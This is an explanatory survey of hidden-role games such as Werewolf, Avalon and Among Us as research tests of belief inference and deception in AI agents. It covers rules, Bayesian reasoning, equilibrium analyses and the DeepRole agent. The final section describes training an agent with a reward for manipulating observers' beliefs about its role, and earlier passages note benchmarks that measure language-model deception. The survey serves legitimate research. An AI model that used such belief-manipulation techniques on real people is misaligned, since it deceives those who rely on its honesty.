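# Hidden-role games as tests of belief inference and deception in trained agents

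## What are hidden-role games, and what can they test?

A hidden-role game, also called a social deduction game, is a team game in which every player receives a secret role and most players do not know who is on their side. Members of the smaller team, called the informed minority, learn each other's identities at the start and then hide among the other players, who try to find them and vote them out. Well-known examples include Werewolf, Avalon and Among Us. Computer scientists use these games to train and test artificial agents because a good player apparently has to work out whom to trust, sense who suspects whom, and tell or detect lies, none of which matters in chess or Go.

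Hidden-role games go back to Mafia, which Dmitry Davidoff created in 1986 as a psychology student at Moscow State University. The game spread through Soviet dormitories and summer camps and reached the rest of Europe and the United States in the 1990s. In 1997 Andrew Plotkin replaced the gangsters with werewolves because he thought a werewolf better fit the idea of an enemy who looks normal by day. The rules stayed the same, and the two names are now interchangeable.

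### The rules of three games

Werewolf needs a moderator who does not play. In a common version, two players are werewolves, one is the seer, and everyone else is a plain villager. At night, all players close their eyes. The werewolves open theirs, see one another and silently agree on a victim. Then the seer points at one player, and the moderator signals whether that player is a werewolf. By day, the moderator announces who died, and the survivors argue and vote to remove one player, who usually shows the group their card. The villagers win when no werewolves are left, and the werewolves win when there are as many of them as villagers.

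Deaths, speeches and votes are public, while the cards, the werewolves' deliberations and the seer's findings are private. A villager has little evidence. Plotkin (1998), in *Mind Mind Game Game*, listed demeanour, expression, words and other people's accusations, along with the record of who has died and what they said. The seer knows more but cannot prove it, and will probably die the next night if they seem well informed, so they have to make true accusations as discreetly as the werewolves make false ones.

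Avalon, designed by Don Eskridge, replaces the killing with missions, and nobody leaves the game early. *Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games* (Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2019) uses the five-player version, with three members of the Resistance and two Spies. The Spies know each other. One Resistance player, Merlin, knows who the Spies are, and one of the Spies is the Assassin. In each of up to five rounds, a player proposes a mission team of two or three, and all five vote openly on it. If no majority approves, the next player proposes a team, but the Spies win the game if five proposals are rejected in one round. The members of an approved team secretly choose success or failure. Resistance players must choose success, Spies may choose either, and the mission fails if anyone chooses failure. Everyone learns how many members chose failure, but not which ones. The Spies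 win if three missions fail. If three succeed, the Resistance wins unless the Assassin then correctly names Merlin, which gives the Spies the win.

These rules produce hard evidence, which Werewolf mostly lacks. When a mission of two fails, at least one of the two is a Spy. A successful mission proves much less, because a Spy may have chosen success to look trustworthy. Merlin has a sharper version of the seer's problem, because the Resistance needs Merlin's knowledge while the Assassin watches for whoever seems to have it. Human players talk throughout, but Serrino and colleagues studied only proposals, votes and missions. They estimate that even without talk, the game has at least 10^56 situations that players can tell apart, more than the number of positions in chess.

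Among Us is a 2018 video game from Innersloth. Most players are crewmates with maintenance tasks to finish on a spaceship or a similar map. Up to three are impostors, who look like crewmates and kill them when nobody is watching. Whoever finds a body can report it, which starts a meeting where the players talk and vote on whom to eject. Research versions are simpler. *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) uses a small grid of rooms and one impostor. Players see everything in their own room and nothing elsewhere, and a crewmate busy with a task sees nothing for a few steps. After a report, each player speaks twice, in random order, and then all vote. The crewmates win by completing every task or ejecting the impostor, and the impostor wins when only one crewmate is left.

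The players move around before they talk, so they can make claims about what happened that others can check. If one says "I was in the left-hand room with Blue", Blue can confirm or deny it. Sarkar and colleagues contrast this with Mafia, where they call players' statements unfalsifiable. That is a little too strong for groups that reveal the roles of dead players, because someone who pretends to be the seer and accuses a villager is exposed when that villager dies. But this check comes only after the villagers have lost a player.

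Related games change who knows what. One Night Werewolf lasts a single night and day. The review *One Night Ultimate Werewolf Daybreak* explains that some roles shuffle the cards during the night, so players may wake up on another side without knowing it. In Secret Hitler, the fascists know one another and know who Hitler is, but *Secret Hitler is a board game about lying* says that Hitler starts out as ignorant as the liberals. In Blood on the Clocktower, a neutral storyteller may give some players false information, and dead players can still talk and have one vote left.

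### Agents that learn to play

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and reward. The agent has a policy, a rule that gives a probability for each available move given everything the agent has seen so far. As the agent plays, it receives a number called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the policy to make moves that led to high rewards more likely. The simplest choice in a hidden-role game is an outcome-only reward, such as +1 for every member of the winning team and −1 for every member of the losing team. A designer can add a belief reward, which an agent earns by identifying hidden roles correctly or by changing what other players believe or how they vote.

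In self-play, an agent trains by playing with and against copies or earlier versions of itself. Its opponents improve as it does, and nobody has to collect human games. Serrino and colleagues trained DeepRole, their Avalon agent, this way, without any human data. An agent trained only with copies of itself may learn to interpret only its own habits, so they then had DeepRole play people.

A language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. To use one as a player, a program gives it a written account of the rules, its role and everything the player has seen, then treats the text it produces as its next speech or move. When the model has to act rather than talk, Sarkar and colleagues restrict its output to legal moves. Some studies test an existing model without further training, which shows what it learned from general text.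 Others apply reinforcement fine-tuning, which trains the existing model further with reinforcement learning. Only comparing the model before and after this training can show that the games taught it something.

### Three abilities in one conversation

Suppose six players are alive on the first day of a Werewolf game, and two are werewolves. Ben, a werewolf, speaks first, "Carla is very quiet. I'd vote for her." Dev, a villager, answers, "Nobody had said anything yet. We were all quiet." Elena, another villager, laughs. Ben says, "Fair enough, that was nerves. But she still hasn't told us what she thinks." Elena, who had meant to vote for Ben, votes for Carla instead, and Carla is eliminated.

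Dev is inferring roles. Two of the five other players are werewolves, so before anyone spoke, Dev had reason to give each of them a 40% chance of being one. Ben's odd remark is evidence, and Dev might now raise Ben's chance to 60%. A full role belief is a probability for every possible assignment of roles to the other players, and there is a correct way to calculate it from the evidence.

Ben already knows who the werewolves are, but he needs to work out how he looks to the others. This requires a second-order belief, an estimate of what another player believes. He infers from Dev's answer that Dev suspects him, and from Elena's laugh that she may soon suspect him too. If he had missed both signs, he would probably have kept attacking Carla and made things worse.

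Elena's changed vote is an example of influence, because Ben's words changed what another player believed, or at least what she did. Influence does not require an accurate second-order belief. A player who apologises whenever anyone objects would have said much the same thing as Ben and had the same effect on Elena, with no idea of what she was thinking. A player can also infer a role correctly without influencing anyone, as Dev did by being right about Ben but persuading nobody.

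Each role needs a different mix of these abilities. A villager mostly needs role inference, while a werewolf needs it only to find the seer and otherwise relies on second-order beliefs and influence. Merlin doesn't need to look for the Spies but has to guide the Resistance while keeping the Assassin's suspicions low. An average score over all roles therefore mixes different skills.

Each ability also needs its own measurement. To check a role belief, a researcher can compare it with the roles actually dealt. To check a second-order belief, the researcher has to question both players, because the belief must match what the other player thinks. To measure influence, the researcher compares the listener's belief before and after a message. Sarkar and colleagues built such questions into their game. Before the discussion and between messages, the program polls every crewmate on whom they would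 vote for at that moment, and the answers don't affect play. To track beliefs in the full sense, a player has to revise role beliefs or second-order beliefs correctly as evidence arrives and then act on them, not just answer questions well.

### Why researchers like these games

Outside a game, it is often hard to establish whether a speaker was lying or whether a listener's suspicion was justified. In a hidden-role game, the true roles are on record from the start. *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (2026), a study of language models playing Avalon, says this makes it possible to measure precisely how often players detect deception and to analyze how they fail. It contrasts the game with older tests of theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and intentions to others. Those tests often consist of a short story about someone with a false belief, and GPT-4 already passed the classic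 ones. Avalon requires a player to keep revising its opinion of several others over many rounds, which a fixed story does not.

The rules also give some players a reason to deceive, so researchers don't have to trick a model into lying. In Among Us, crewmates gain by cooperating and exposing impostors, while impostors can survive only by deceiving. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the game as a benchmark for deception for this reason. Because the role demands deception, an impostor's lie is evidence that a model can deceive when its role requires it, but only weak evidence about whether it would deceive unasked.

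*Triadic Werewolf* (2026) describes Werewolf as the canonical testbed for language-model agents under deception. Most versions in use are text-only, which removes demeanour and expression from Plotkin's list of clues and leaves words, votes and deaths. *Lies We Can See* (2026) instead moves Among Us into a three-dimensional world where agents can also deceive without words.

### What a win shows

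Wins are the easiest thing to count, but a win alone doesn't show any of the three abilities. Suppose a game has one werewolf and five villagers, and the villagers vote at random. Five players remain after the first night, and the vote eliminates the werewolf with probability 1/5. If it misses, three players remain after the second night, and the next vote succeeds with probability 1/3. If that vote also misses, the werewolf faces a single villager and wins. Villagers who infer nothing therefore win 1/5 + 4/5 × 1/3 = 7/15 of their games, or about 47%.

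Plotkin (1997), in *Werewolf Statistics*, simulated many such set-ups. With two werewolves, villagers who vote at random win 23% of games with eight players (not counting the moderator), 16% with nine and 30% with ten. Adding one villager can therefore hurt the villagers' side, because it changes whether the last elimination comes at night or by day. In the eight-player game, the werewolves win 77% of the time against random voters without deceiving anyone, so a win rate means little unless it is compared with the result of random play in the same set-up.

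Braverman, Etesami and Mossel (2008), in *Mafia*, proved that villagers without a seer can do no better than eliminate players at random. The werewolves can follow any procedure the villagers adopt, behaving exactly as villagers would until they hold a majority. Until then, the villagers can't identify them from their behavior, so each vote removes a random player. Without a seer, the two sides have comparable chances when the number of werewolves is on the order of the square root of the number of players. With one seer, the werewolves need to be a fixed fraction of all players for the chances to be comparable. The proof assumes that werewolves imitate villagers perfectly. Roles can be inferred from behavior only because real werewolves, human or artificial, make remarks like Ben's.

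Players can also win the other games without insight into one another. Crewmates can win by finishing their tasks without suspecting the right player. An Assassin who picks at random among the three Resistance players finds Merlin one time in three. A player who follows a simple rule, such as voting for whoever looks most suspicious, may do well without tracking anyone's beliefs.

A player can also judge well and still lose, as Dev did. He read Ben correctly, but with Carla gone, the next night leaves two villagers against two werewolves, which ends the game. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (2026) makes the general point that the final outcome may not reveal how good a player's decisions were.

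## What should an ideal player believe, and must it model the others?

An ideal player works out its role belief with Bayes' rule. Before play starts, every possible assignment of roles has a prior probability, which follows from the way the cards are dealt. As the game goes on, the player multiplies each prior by a likelihood, the probability that the events so far would have happened if that assignment were the true one. It then divides by the total, so that the probabilities add up to 1:

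P(roles | events) = P(roles) × P(events | roles) ÷ the sum of the same product over all assignments

The rules of the game supply the prior. They don't supply the likelihood, which depends on what people in each role tend to do.

### One fail card

In a game of five-player Avalon, A is an ordinary member of the Resistance and knows that two of B, C, D and E are spies. There are six possible pairs, and A starts by giving each a probability of 1/6. B and C go on the first mission, and exactly one fail card appears. For simplicity, A ignores everything else, including who proposed the team and how people voted.

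Suppose that each spy on a mission plays "fail" with probability p, independently of the other. If B and C are both spies, the probability of exactly one "fail" is 2p(1−p). If only one of them is a spy, it is p. If the spies are D and E, the mission cannot fail.

| Spies | Likelihood of one fail card | Belief if p = 0.5 | Belief if p = 0.8 | Belief if p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B and C | 2p(1−p) | 0.20 | 0.091 | 0 |
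| B and D | p | 0.20 | 0.227 | 0.25 |
| B and E | p | 0.20 | 0.227 | 0.25 |
| C and D | p | 0.20 | 0.227 | 0.25 |
| C and E | p | 0.20 | 0.227 | 0.25 |
| D and E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **B is a spy (first three rows)** | | **0.60** | **0.545** | **0.50** |

In general, B is a spy with probability (2−p)/(3−p). The bolder the spies, the less a single fail card counts against B, because two bold spies would probably have played two fail cards. At p = 1, B, C, D and E are each 50% likely to be spies, as they were before the mission. But A has learned that one spy is B or C and the other is D or E. A full role belief includes this information, which is lost in a list of separate suspicions, one per player.

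Even the column for p = 0.5, where A crosses out the impossible pair and treats the other five as equally likely, depends on an assumption about how the others play. It is right only if all five pairs would have produced one fail card equally often. That condition also holds for spies who always sabotage but have agreed that only one of them plays "fail" when both are on a mission. So if spies always sabotage, B's probability of being a spy is 50% if they act independently and 60% if they coordinate. DeepRole, the Avalon agent of Serrino and colleagues, takes its likelihoods from the strategies it has computed for each role.

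In *CSP4SDG*, Xu, Meng and colleagues (2025) built a program that separates logic from assumptions about behavior. It first removes every assignment of roles that contradicts hard evidence, then scores the rest with weights for claims, accusations and votes. They ran it on recorded six-player Avalon games in which no loyal player lied about their role. Using only public evidence, the first step identified players' exact roles with 28% accuracy, compared with 27% for guessing, and adding the weights raised this to 34%. But a poor model of behavior can do worse than none. In Mafia games, adding suspicions and votes raised the accuracy for individual players from 70% to 73% but lowered the accuracy of the single most likely assignment from 90% to 76%.

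### How many werewolves make a fair game?

Theorists of Mafia avoid guessing p by assuming the worst case, that werewolves imitate villagers perfectly. Without a seer, villagers who apply Bayes' rule then suspect every survivor equally and can do no better than vote at random.

Even choosing a victim at random takes some care, since the werewolves vote too. In the procedure of Braverman and colleagues, all players announce a number at the same moment, and the remainder after dividing the sum by the number of players determines the victim. The result is random if at least one player chooses a number at random, and the villagers can enforce it with their votes as long as they are a majority.

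Migdał (2010), in *A mathematical model of the Mafia game*, derived exact chances for this kind of play. A lone werewolf among n players wins with probability of roughly 1/√n. The square root appears because the villagers choose only every other victim. With more werewolves, their chance at first grows almost in proportion to their number, so the number needed for an even chance of winning also follows a square root. Braverman and colleagues found in simulations that this number is about 0.643√n, which is 6 werewolves among 100 players and 64 among 10,000. Yao (2008), in *A Theoretical Study of Mafia Games*, showed that their theorem as printed did not guarantee the square-root result and supplied bounds that do.

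The imitation argument has an exception at the very end of the game. In *Optimal Strategy in Werewolf Game*, Wang (2024) considered rules under which play continues when the sides are equal. When two werewolves face two villagers, the werewolves can accept the random choice if it falls on a villager. If it falls on a werewolf, they can both vote for the same villager and force a tie, which a random draw settles. This raises their chance of winning from 3/4 to 7/8, and they no longer need to hide.

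With a seer, the villagers have a reasonable chance against far more werewolves, and Braverman and colleagues found that this depends more on the villagers the seer clears than on the werewolves the seer names. The seer lives long enough to check about half of the werewolves at best, and in a large game the other half would still beat villagers who vote at random. In their strategy, the seer checks random players for a while, sends an encrypted list of confirmed villagers to everyone on it, and then asks the group to vote the seer out. The seer's card proves that the list is genuine. From then on, the confirmed villagers secretly agree on victims from outside the list, much as the werewolves do at night.

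Braverman and colleagues proved that in large games this strategy gives the villagers a real chance of winning if werewolves make up less than 1/49 of the players, and near certainty if the fraction is tiny. But werewolves making up any fixed fraction of the players also keep some chance of winning, because they may kill the seer early. Wang objects that the strategy doesn't carry over to ordinary games, where people talk only in public and eliminated players don't show their roles. Braverman and colleagues have a version without private messages, in which the seer waits until the confirmed villagers are a majority and then publishes the list. It still requires the seer's card to be shown, and they could not prove that the villagers' chance of winning approaches certainty as werewolves become rarer.

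These strategies give only bounds. *How to Defeat a Mafia (of Size 1)* (Brand, 2026) gives the first provably optimal strategies for a game with a seer, in the case of one seer and one werewolf. On the first day, the players use secure multi-party computation, a cryptographic method for computing a result from secret inputs without revealing anything else about them. The computation publishes a message from every player without showing who sent which. The seer's message lists all the other players' names in random order, locked so that the group can open them only one at a time. Each day the group opens the next name and votes that player out, while the seer checks players from the other end of the list, so the villagers never vote out the seer or anyone the seer has cleared.

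A werewolf who poses as a second seer loses by the second day in any game of five or more players, since the villagers can vote out both claimants. Its best strategy is to pass as a villager by day and kill at random by night. Brand calculated that the werewolf then wins a game of n players with probability close to 1/n for large odd n and 1.5/n for large even n. With 25 players, its chance of winning is about 4%, compared with about 25% without a seer. Optimal play with two or more werewolves remains an open problem, because one of them can pose as the seer while another poses as a villager.

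In none of these strategies does a villager judge anyone's character. The villagers win by controlling who knows what.

### Solving Avalon

*Hidden-Role Games* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extended this approach to hidden-role games in general, which first required a definition of optimal play. An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player or team gains by deviating alone. The Nash equilibrium considers only one player at a time, so a team can be stuck with a bad joint plan that no single member can improve. In a hidden-role equilibrium, the uninformed team instead chooses the joint plan with the best guaranteed result, assuming that the informed minority knows the plan and responds as well as it can.

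To make this precise, they split each player into a loyal and a disloyal version who share one name. The other players see each action and the name of the player who took it, but not which version acted. This split fixes the teams, so the mathematics of ordinary team games applies.

The uninformed team has to commit to its plan first. If the spies committed first, the loyal players could agree on a long random password that the spies' plan doesn't contain, and all say it at the start. Anyone who didn't say it would be exposed as a spy. The order of commitment makes no difference in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, but it generally does in team games, even when everyone knows the teams, as *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games* (2025) notes.

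Private messages also affect how often the loyal players can win. In one game, five players, one of them secretly an adversary, choose heads or tails at the same time, and the loyal players win only if all five choices match. Public discussion doesn't help them, because the adversary hears every plan and does the opposite. They can do no better than choosing at random, which wins 1 time in 16. Carminati and colleagues show that with private messages they can win 1 time in 6, by sometimes giving one player the opposite instruction from the rest. If that player is the adversary and reverses the instruction, all five choices match.

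Private messages also make many games much easier to solve. If there were a trusted coordinator, then on every turn loyal players would report what they have seen and follow the coordinator's instructions, while spies could send false reports and ignore their instructions. The loyal players would have no decisions to make, so if a single adversary controlled all the spies, the game would reduce to a two-player zero-sum game between the coordinator and that adversary, which standard algorithms can solve. Real games have no coordinator, but the players can simulate one with secure multi-party computation if more than half of them are loyal.

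Treating the spies as one adversary is pessimistic in general, since real spies can't read each other's minds. In Avalon with five or six players it makes no difference, because the spies already know one another and have no other useful information to share. After simplifying the game, Carminati and colleagues calculated exactly how often the Resistance wins when both sides play optimally. Some versions add Mordred, a spy whom Merlin cannot see. Others also add Percival, a Resistance player who sees Merlin and the spy Morgana but doesn't know which is which.

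| Special roles | Resistance wins, 5 players | Resistance wins, 6 players |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 33.3% |
| Merlin | 66.7% | 75.0% |
| Merlin, Mordred | 41.0% | 52.5% |
| Merlin, two Mordreds | 27.8% | 29.1% |
| Merlin, Mordred, Percival, Morgana | 55.8% | too large to solve |

Some of these numbers have simple explanations. In the five-player game without special roles, the spies lose nothing by letting both two-person missions succeed. The Resistance then needs one success in the other three missions, which each have three people. Only one of the ten possible trios is free of spies, so the Resistance has a 3/10 chance of finding it in three attempts. When Merlin is the only special role, Merlin can share knowledge with the team without giving the Assassin any clue. The Resistance therefore always completes three missions, and the Assassin finds Merlin one time in three, no better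 than a blind guess.

With two Mordreds, Merlin sees no spies but still helps the Resistance, because there is only one Merlin card. In the equilibrium, the spies don't claim to have it, so the coordinator knows one loyal player for certain, which leaves six possible loyal trios. The coordinator sends Merlin and a randomly chosen decoy on all three missions and gives the third seat to a different player each time. The probability that one of these three teams has no spies is 1/2. If it is the first team, the Assassin must choose among three players. If it is a later one, the Assassin knows that Merlin is one of the two who went every time, but not which. The Resistance therefore wins with probability 1/6 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/18, or 27.8%.

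The values are not a target for ordinary play, because people at a table talk in public and can't run cryptographic protocols in their heads. Nobody has an equally general way to calculate the values for public talk alone. Carminati and colleagues expect that people would not understand most of the optimal strategies.

### A strategy or a person?

In these solutions, an optimal player needs only the strategy that everyone in a given role is assumed to follow, not an understanding of the individual players. If Ben and Carla swapped seats and histories, the player would swap its beliefs about them and change nothing else. Even the Avalon plan with a decoy, which manages the Assassin's suspicions, doesn't require a second-order belief, meaning a belief about what this particular Assassin believes. The coordinator can calculate in advance how any rational Assassin would reason from those missions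 without knowing anything about this one, and an agent could follow the plan from a table of instructions.

An ideal player might not even need correct beliefs about roles. Suppose A expects the spies to let two-person missions succeed, as they can in equilibrium, and then a fail card appears. With p = 0, every possible pair of spies has a likelihood of zero, so Bayes' rule divides zero by zero and gives no answer. If p is instead very small, B is a spy with probability close to 2/3. So before A can form any belief, it has to guess why someone departed from the expected strategy. But the equilibrium plan still specifies which team to send next, and the Resistance wins at least 30% of its games by following it.

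This guarantee holds however the spies play, but only if the loyal players all follow the plan. Serrino and colleagues point out that teammates may be following a different equilibrium, or none. A player may therefore need to model its own side as well as the enemy. For example, a Resistance player who joins a group of strangers may have to learn how these particular people signal and vote, just to cooperate with them.

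Weak opponents give another reason to go beyond the equilibrium. Migdał notes that real werewolves may give themselves away, for instance by blushing when accused. In the game with one werewolf and five villagers, the villagers win 47% of the time by voting at random. If nerves make the werewolf twice as likely to be voted out as any one villager, the first vote succeeds with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 1/2, so the villagers win 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3 of their games. To gain this much, they only need to know how werewolves behave on average, which an agent could learn from many games without telling one player from another.

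Modelling individual players means using a different likelihood for each. In the fail card example, suppose A knows from earlier games that B plays "fail" 90% of the time as a spy, while C does so only 30% of the time. The likelihood of one fail card is then 0.66 if B and C are both spies, 0.9 for each pair of spies that includes B but not C, and 0.3 for each pair that includes C but not B. B is a spy with probability 80%, and C with probability 41%. If A had used the average rate of 60% for both, each would have had a 58% probability of being a spy.

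Such knowledge can also mislead. If C realizes that A expects caution and starts playing "fail" 90% of the time too, the correct probability that C is a spy is 52%, but A still believes it is 41%. To notice the danger, A needs a second-order belief about what C thinks A expects. A fixed equilibrium plan avoids this problem because it is designed for spies who know the plan. A player who departs from it to exploit someone loses that protection, and so needs good evidence of how that person plays. A single game of Avalon has at most five missions, and most roles stay hidden until the end, so this evidence has to come mainly from earlier games with the same people.

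## What did agents without language learn about hidden roles?

Between 2019 and 2022, before this line of research shifted to language models, several groups built agents whose only inputs were moves and votes. These agents could not have learned about lying or suspicion from human text, so any knowledge of hidden roles came from their training games or from their designers. If a designer wrote the rule for updating beliefs, the agent may track roles very well, but its success does not show that it learned to do so by playing.

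### How DeepRole chooses its moves

DeepRole, the Avalon agent that Serrino and colleagues built in 2019, plays without talk. Exact solutions of Avalon, which assume private messages, came four years later, so DeepRole had to approximate. It uses counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), a method from computer poker. CFR works with information sets, groups of situations that a player cannot tell apart. For an ordinary Resistance player, for example, all deals that fit their own card and the public events so far belong to one information set. CFR improves the strategies of all five players together:

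1. At the start, all legal moves in an information set are equally likely.
2. For each move, the program calculates how well the player would do by always choosing it there, while all other strategies stay the same.
3. It subtracts how well the player does with the current mixture of moves. The difference is the player's regret at not having chosen that move. The program weights the regret by how likely the deal and the other players' moves are to lead to this point, and adds it to a running total.
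4. If a total is negative, the program resets it to zero. In the next round, the player chooses moves in proportion to their totals.
5. After many rounds, the program averages the strategies, leaving out the earliest ones.

Suppose a spy on a mission would win 60% of the time by playing "success" and 50% by playing "fail". A spy who mixes the two equally wins 55%, so the regret is 5 points for "success" and −5 for "fail". The negative regret is set to zero, so the spy always plays "success" in the next round of training. A successful mission is then no longer evidence that its members are loyal, and as the Resistance players adapt to this, "fail" may become the better move again. Averaging the spy's strategy over many rounds gives a mixture of the two moves.

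In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the average strategies provably approach an equilibrium. There is no such guarantee with five players, and Carminati and colleagues later noted that none of the early learning agents for hidden-role games had a guarantee of this kind. Serrino and colleagues therefore had to test by experiment whether the strategies worked well.

Avalon is also too large for CFR to work through from start to finish, so DeepRole plans only as far as the next team proposal and uses a neural network to estimate the value of the position at that point. It has 45 of these networks, one for each combination of successful missions (zero to two), failed missions (zero to two) and proposal number within the round (one to five). Each network takes as input the proposer and a probability for every assignment of roles. Its win-probability layer estimates how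 often the Resistance would win under each assignment, and a fixed calculation converts these estimates into the value of the position for each player, given what that player might know.

The program trained the networks in stages, from the end of the game back to the start. At the last proposals, so little of the game remains that CFR could solve random positions directly by playing all five seats. The program trained that stage's networks on these solutions, then used the networks' values to solve positions from the stage before. Each network learned from up to 120,000 positions, and the whole process took about 48 hours on 480 processor cores.

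### Sixty possible assignments

In five-player Avalon there are ten possible pairs of spies. Either spy can be the Assassin, and any of the three Resistance players can be Merlin, which makes 10 × 2 × 3 = 60 assignments. DeepRole keeps a probability for each of them and updates it with a version of Bayes' rule:

P(assignment | events) ∝ P(assignment) × K × L₁ × L₂ × L₃ × L₄ × L₅

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The prior, P(assignment), is 1/60. K is 0 if the events contradict the assignment and 1 otherwise. L₁ is the probability of player 1's moves, given the role and knowledge they would have under the assignment, and L₂ to L₅ are the same probabilities for the other players.

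K is necessary because the program calculates the likelihood for each player separately. In the fail card example, if D and E were the spies, B and C would both have had to play "success" on their mission, so each one's play has probability 1. Each probability makes sense by itself, but together they contradict the fail card. Without K, this impossible pair of spies could get a higher probability than the true pair, because a real spy plays "fail" only some of the time.

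The 60 probabilities describe what an outsider would believe after seeing only the public events. Removing the assignments that a particular player knows to be false gives that player's belief. Since this works for every seat, the method also gives second-order beliefs with no extra work, provided that the others reason the same way.

Serrino and colleagues wrote the multiplication and the logical check into the program, so DeepRole never had to learn that a failed mission is evidence against its members. It learned the value networks, which shape the strategies used to calculate the likelihoods. Its beliefs are therefore only as good as the assumption that other people play roughly as DeepRole would in their place. It also has no model of individual players, so it treats a cautious spy and a reckless one alike.

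This division of labour continued after DeepRole. In *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models*, Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues (2025) used a language model for conversation and a separate probabilistic model to infer beliefs. Their Avalon agent won 67% of its games in a controlled study with human players.

To find out which parts of DeepRole mattered, Serrino and colleagues removed some of them and let the variants compete. In one variant, they replaced the win-probability layer with a more general layer like the one in DeepStack, the poker program that DeepRole builds on. The networks then needed more training data and made larger errors on new positions, and the agent played worse. It played even worse when they also removed the logical check. Variants that ran 100 rounds of CFR before a move did better than those that ran 10 or 30.

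They also compared DeepRole with five other programs, including one that played at random, one that followed hand-written logical rules, and two that searched through possible continuations. In each test, they filled four of the five seats and compared how often DeepRole and another program won in the fifth. DeepRole won more often in most groups, including every group that already had at least two copies of DeepRole.

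### DeepRole among people

DeepRole played on ProAvalon, a website where people play Avalon. The human players knew which seats belonged to DeepRole and could chat with one another, but DeepRole did not read or write messages. The table shows how often the fifth player's side won, depending on who filled that seat and the other four.

| Fifth player | Other four | All games | As Resistance | As spy | Number of games |
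|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Humans | 48.1% | 40.3% | 59.7% | 1,675 |
| DeepRole | Humans | 60.0% | 51.4% | 67.4% | 80 |
| Human | DeepRole | 38.8% | 25.6% | 57.8% | 1,451 |
| DeepRole | DeepRole | 46.9% | 34.4% | 65.6% | 7,500 |

Replacing one of five humans with DeepRole raised that seat's win rate from 48.1% to 60.0%. This is the study's best-known result, but it rests on 80 games and has a standard error of 5.5 points. DeepRole also happened to be a spy in 43 of those games (54%), while the rules make a player a spy 40% of the time, and spies win more often. Weighting its results by the correct shares lowers its win rate to about 58% and its lead over humans from 12 points to 10. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 9% of the time.

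There are far more games with four DeepRole agents, enough to establish that a fifth copy did better than a human. But the human in these games has nobody to chat with and must cooperate with partners who share a style of play the human may not know. Some of the 8-point difference may therefore come from the fifth copy's familiarity with that style.

Even on a cautious reading, DeepRole did at least about as well as the average player on the site while ignoring all conversation. Moves and votes must therefore contain much of the evidence people need to play at that level, but they are a poor substitute for private messages. When all five players were DeepRole, the Resistance won 34.4% of games, compared with 66.7% in the exact solution. Silence probably explains part of this gap, because a silent Merlin can guide the team only through proposals and votes, which the Assassin also sees.

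Serrino and colleagues also recorded the probability that DeepRole gave to the true pair of spies when it played as a Resistance member in games with four humans. For an ordinary Resistance player, this probability starts at 1/6. It rose quickly towards certainty in games where three missions succeeded, but in games where three missions failed, DeepRole often had not worked out who the spies were.

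That could simply mean that wrong beliefs lose games, since a player who trusts a spy approves bad teams. To look at inference separately, they had DeepRole follow recorded games between five humans from the seat of a Resistance player, with no influence over that player's moves. Its belief in the true pair again rose during play, and faster in games with three successful missions. DeepRole could not have caused these results, so some games must have offered better evidence than others. The recordings do not show how much of the rise came from logic and how much from the learned strategies. In the six-player Avalon games that Xu and colleagues studied, logic alone was hardly better than guessing, which suggests that the strategies contributed a good deal.

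Some of DeepRole's play looks like an understanding of other minds. In a game that a human player posted online, DeepRole, as Merlin, appeared ignorant by repeatedly voting against teams without spies. In another, DeepRole was the Assassin and identified the human as Merlin after the human repeatedly proposed teams without spies. CFR can produce both behaviors without modeling the particular human player. During its calculations, a Merlin who always votes correctly loses to the Assassin, so the regret for not casting an occasional wrong vote grows.

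Human Merlins give themselves away through their moves. Chuchro (2022), in *Training an Assassin AI for The Resistance*, used almost 6,000 five-player games from the same website, in a version that includes Percival and Morgana. Human Assassins found Merlin in 44.8% of the games that reached the final guess, compared with 33.3% for a blind guess. A simple linear classifier found Merlin in 45.9%, using only four facts about each candidate: how many correct votes and proposals they had made, whether their first proposal was correct, and whether they were the first to propose exactly the right team.

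The difference between 44.8% and 45.9% is too small to matter, but the classifier and the humans often succeeded in different games. In a sample of 455 games, both were right in 96, almost exactly the number expected if their successes were unrelated. The humans could read the chat, which was missing from the classifier's data, so they may have relied on clues it didn't have.

### Paying an agent to mislead

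DeepRole was trained only to win. *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser, 2022) added a belief-based reward for deception. In its game, Rescue the General, six soldiers move around a map without talking and see only a few tiles in each direction. Four blue soldiers know where a general is and must drag him to the edge of the map, which takes at least two of them. One red soldier has to find and shoot the general. One green soldier collects wood and has no stake in the fight. Red can see which side the soldiers in view belong to, but blue and green cannot, even for their own teammates.

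The reward, which they call Bayesian belief manipulation, depends on how an action would change an observer's belief that the agent is red. Suppose a blue soldier thinks a nearby stranger has a 20% chance of being red, a 20% chance of being green and a 60% chance of being blue. The stranger, who is red, fires a shot. If a red soldier would fire in that situation half of the time, and a green or blue one 10% of the time, the average probability of a shot is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18. The observer's belief that the stranger is red should therefore grow by a factor of 0.5/0.18, or about 2.8, from 20% to 56%. The reward is minus the natural logarithm of this factor, here about −1.0. An action that red soldiers take half as often as the average soldier would lower the belief to 10% and earn about +0.7.

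To calculate the bonus, red also has to estimate what the observer, blue, thinks red can see. A shot in the general's direction is strong evidence against red if blue knows that red can see the general, but it may mean little if blue doesn't know the general is there. DeepRole works out beliefs about roles with a formula, whereas this agent uses a separate neural network called the deception module. The module learns to predict each player's role from the true answers, and to predict what other players are predicting about the agent itself. The agent uses Bayes' rule only to calculate the bonus.

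Aitchison and colleagues trained four sets of agents with the bonus for red and four without it. Blue players gave each player's true role an average probability of 0.617 when red had trained with the bonus and 0.707 when it had not. A blue player who ignored the game and used only the number of soldiers on each side would score 0.659, so the researchers concluded that the deceptive red players left blue worse off than if it had seen nothing.

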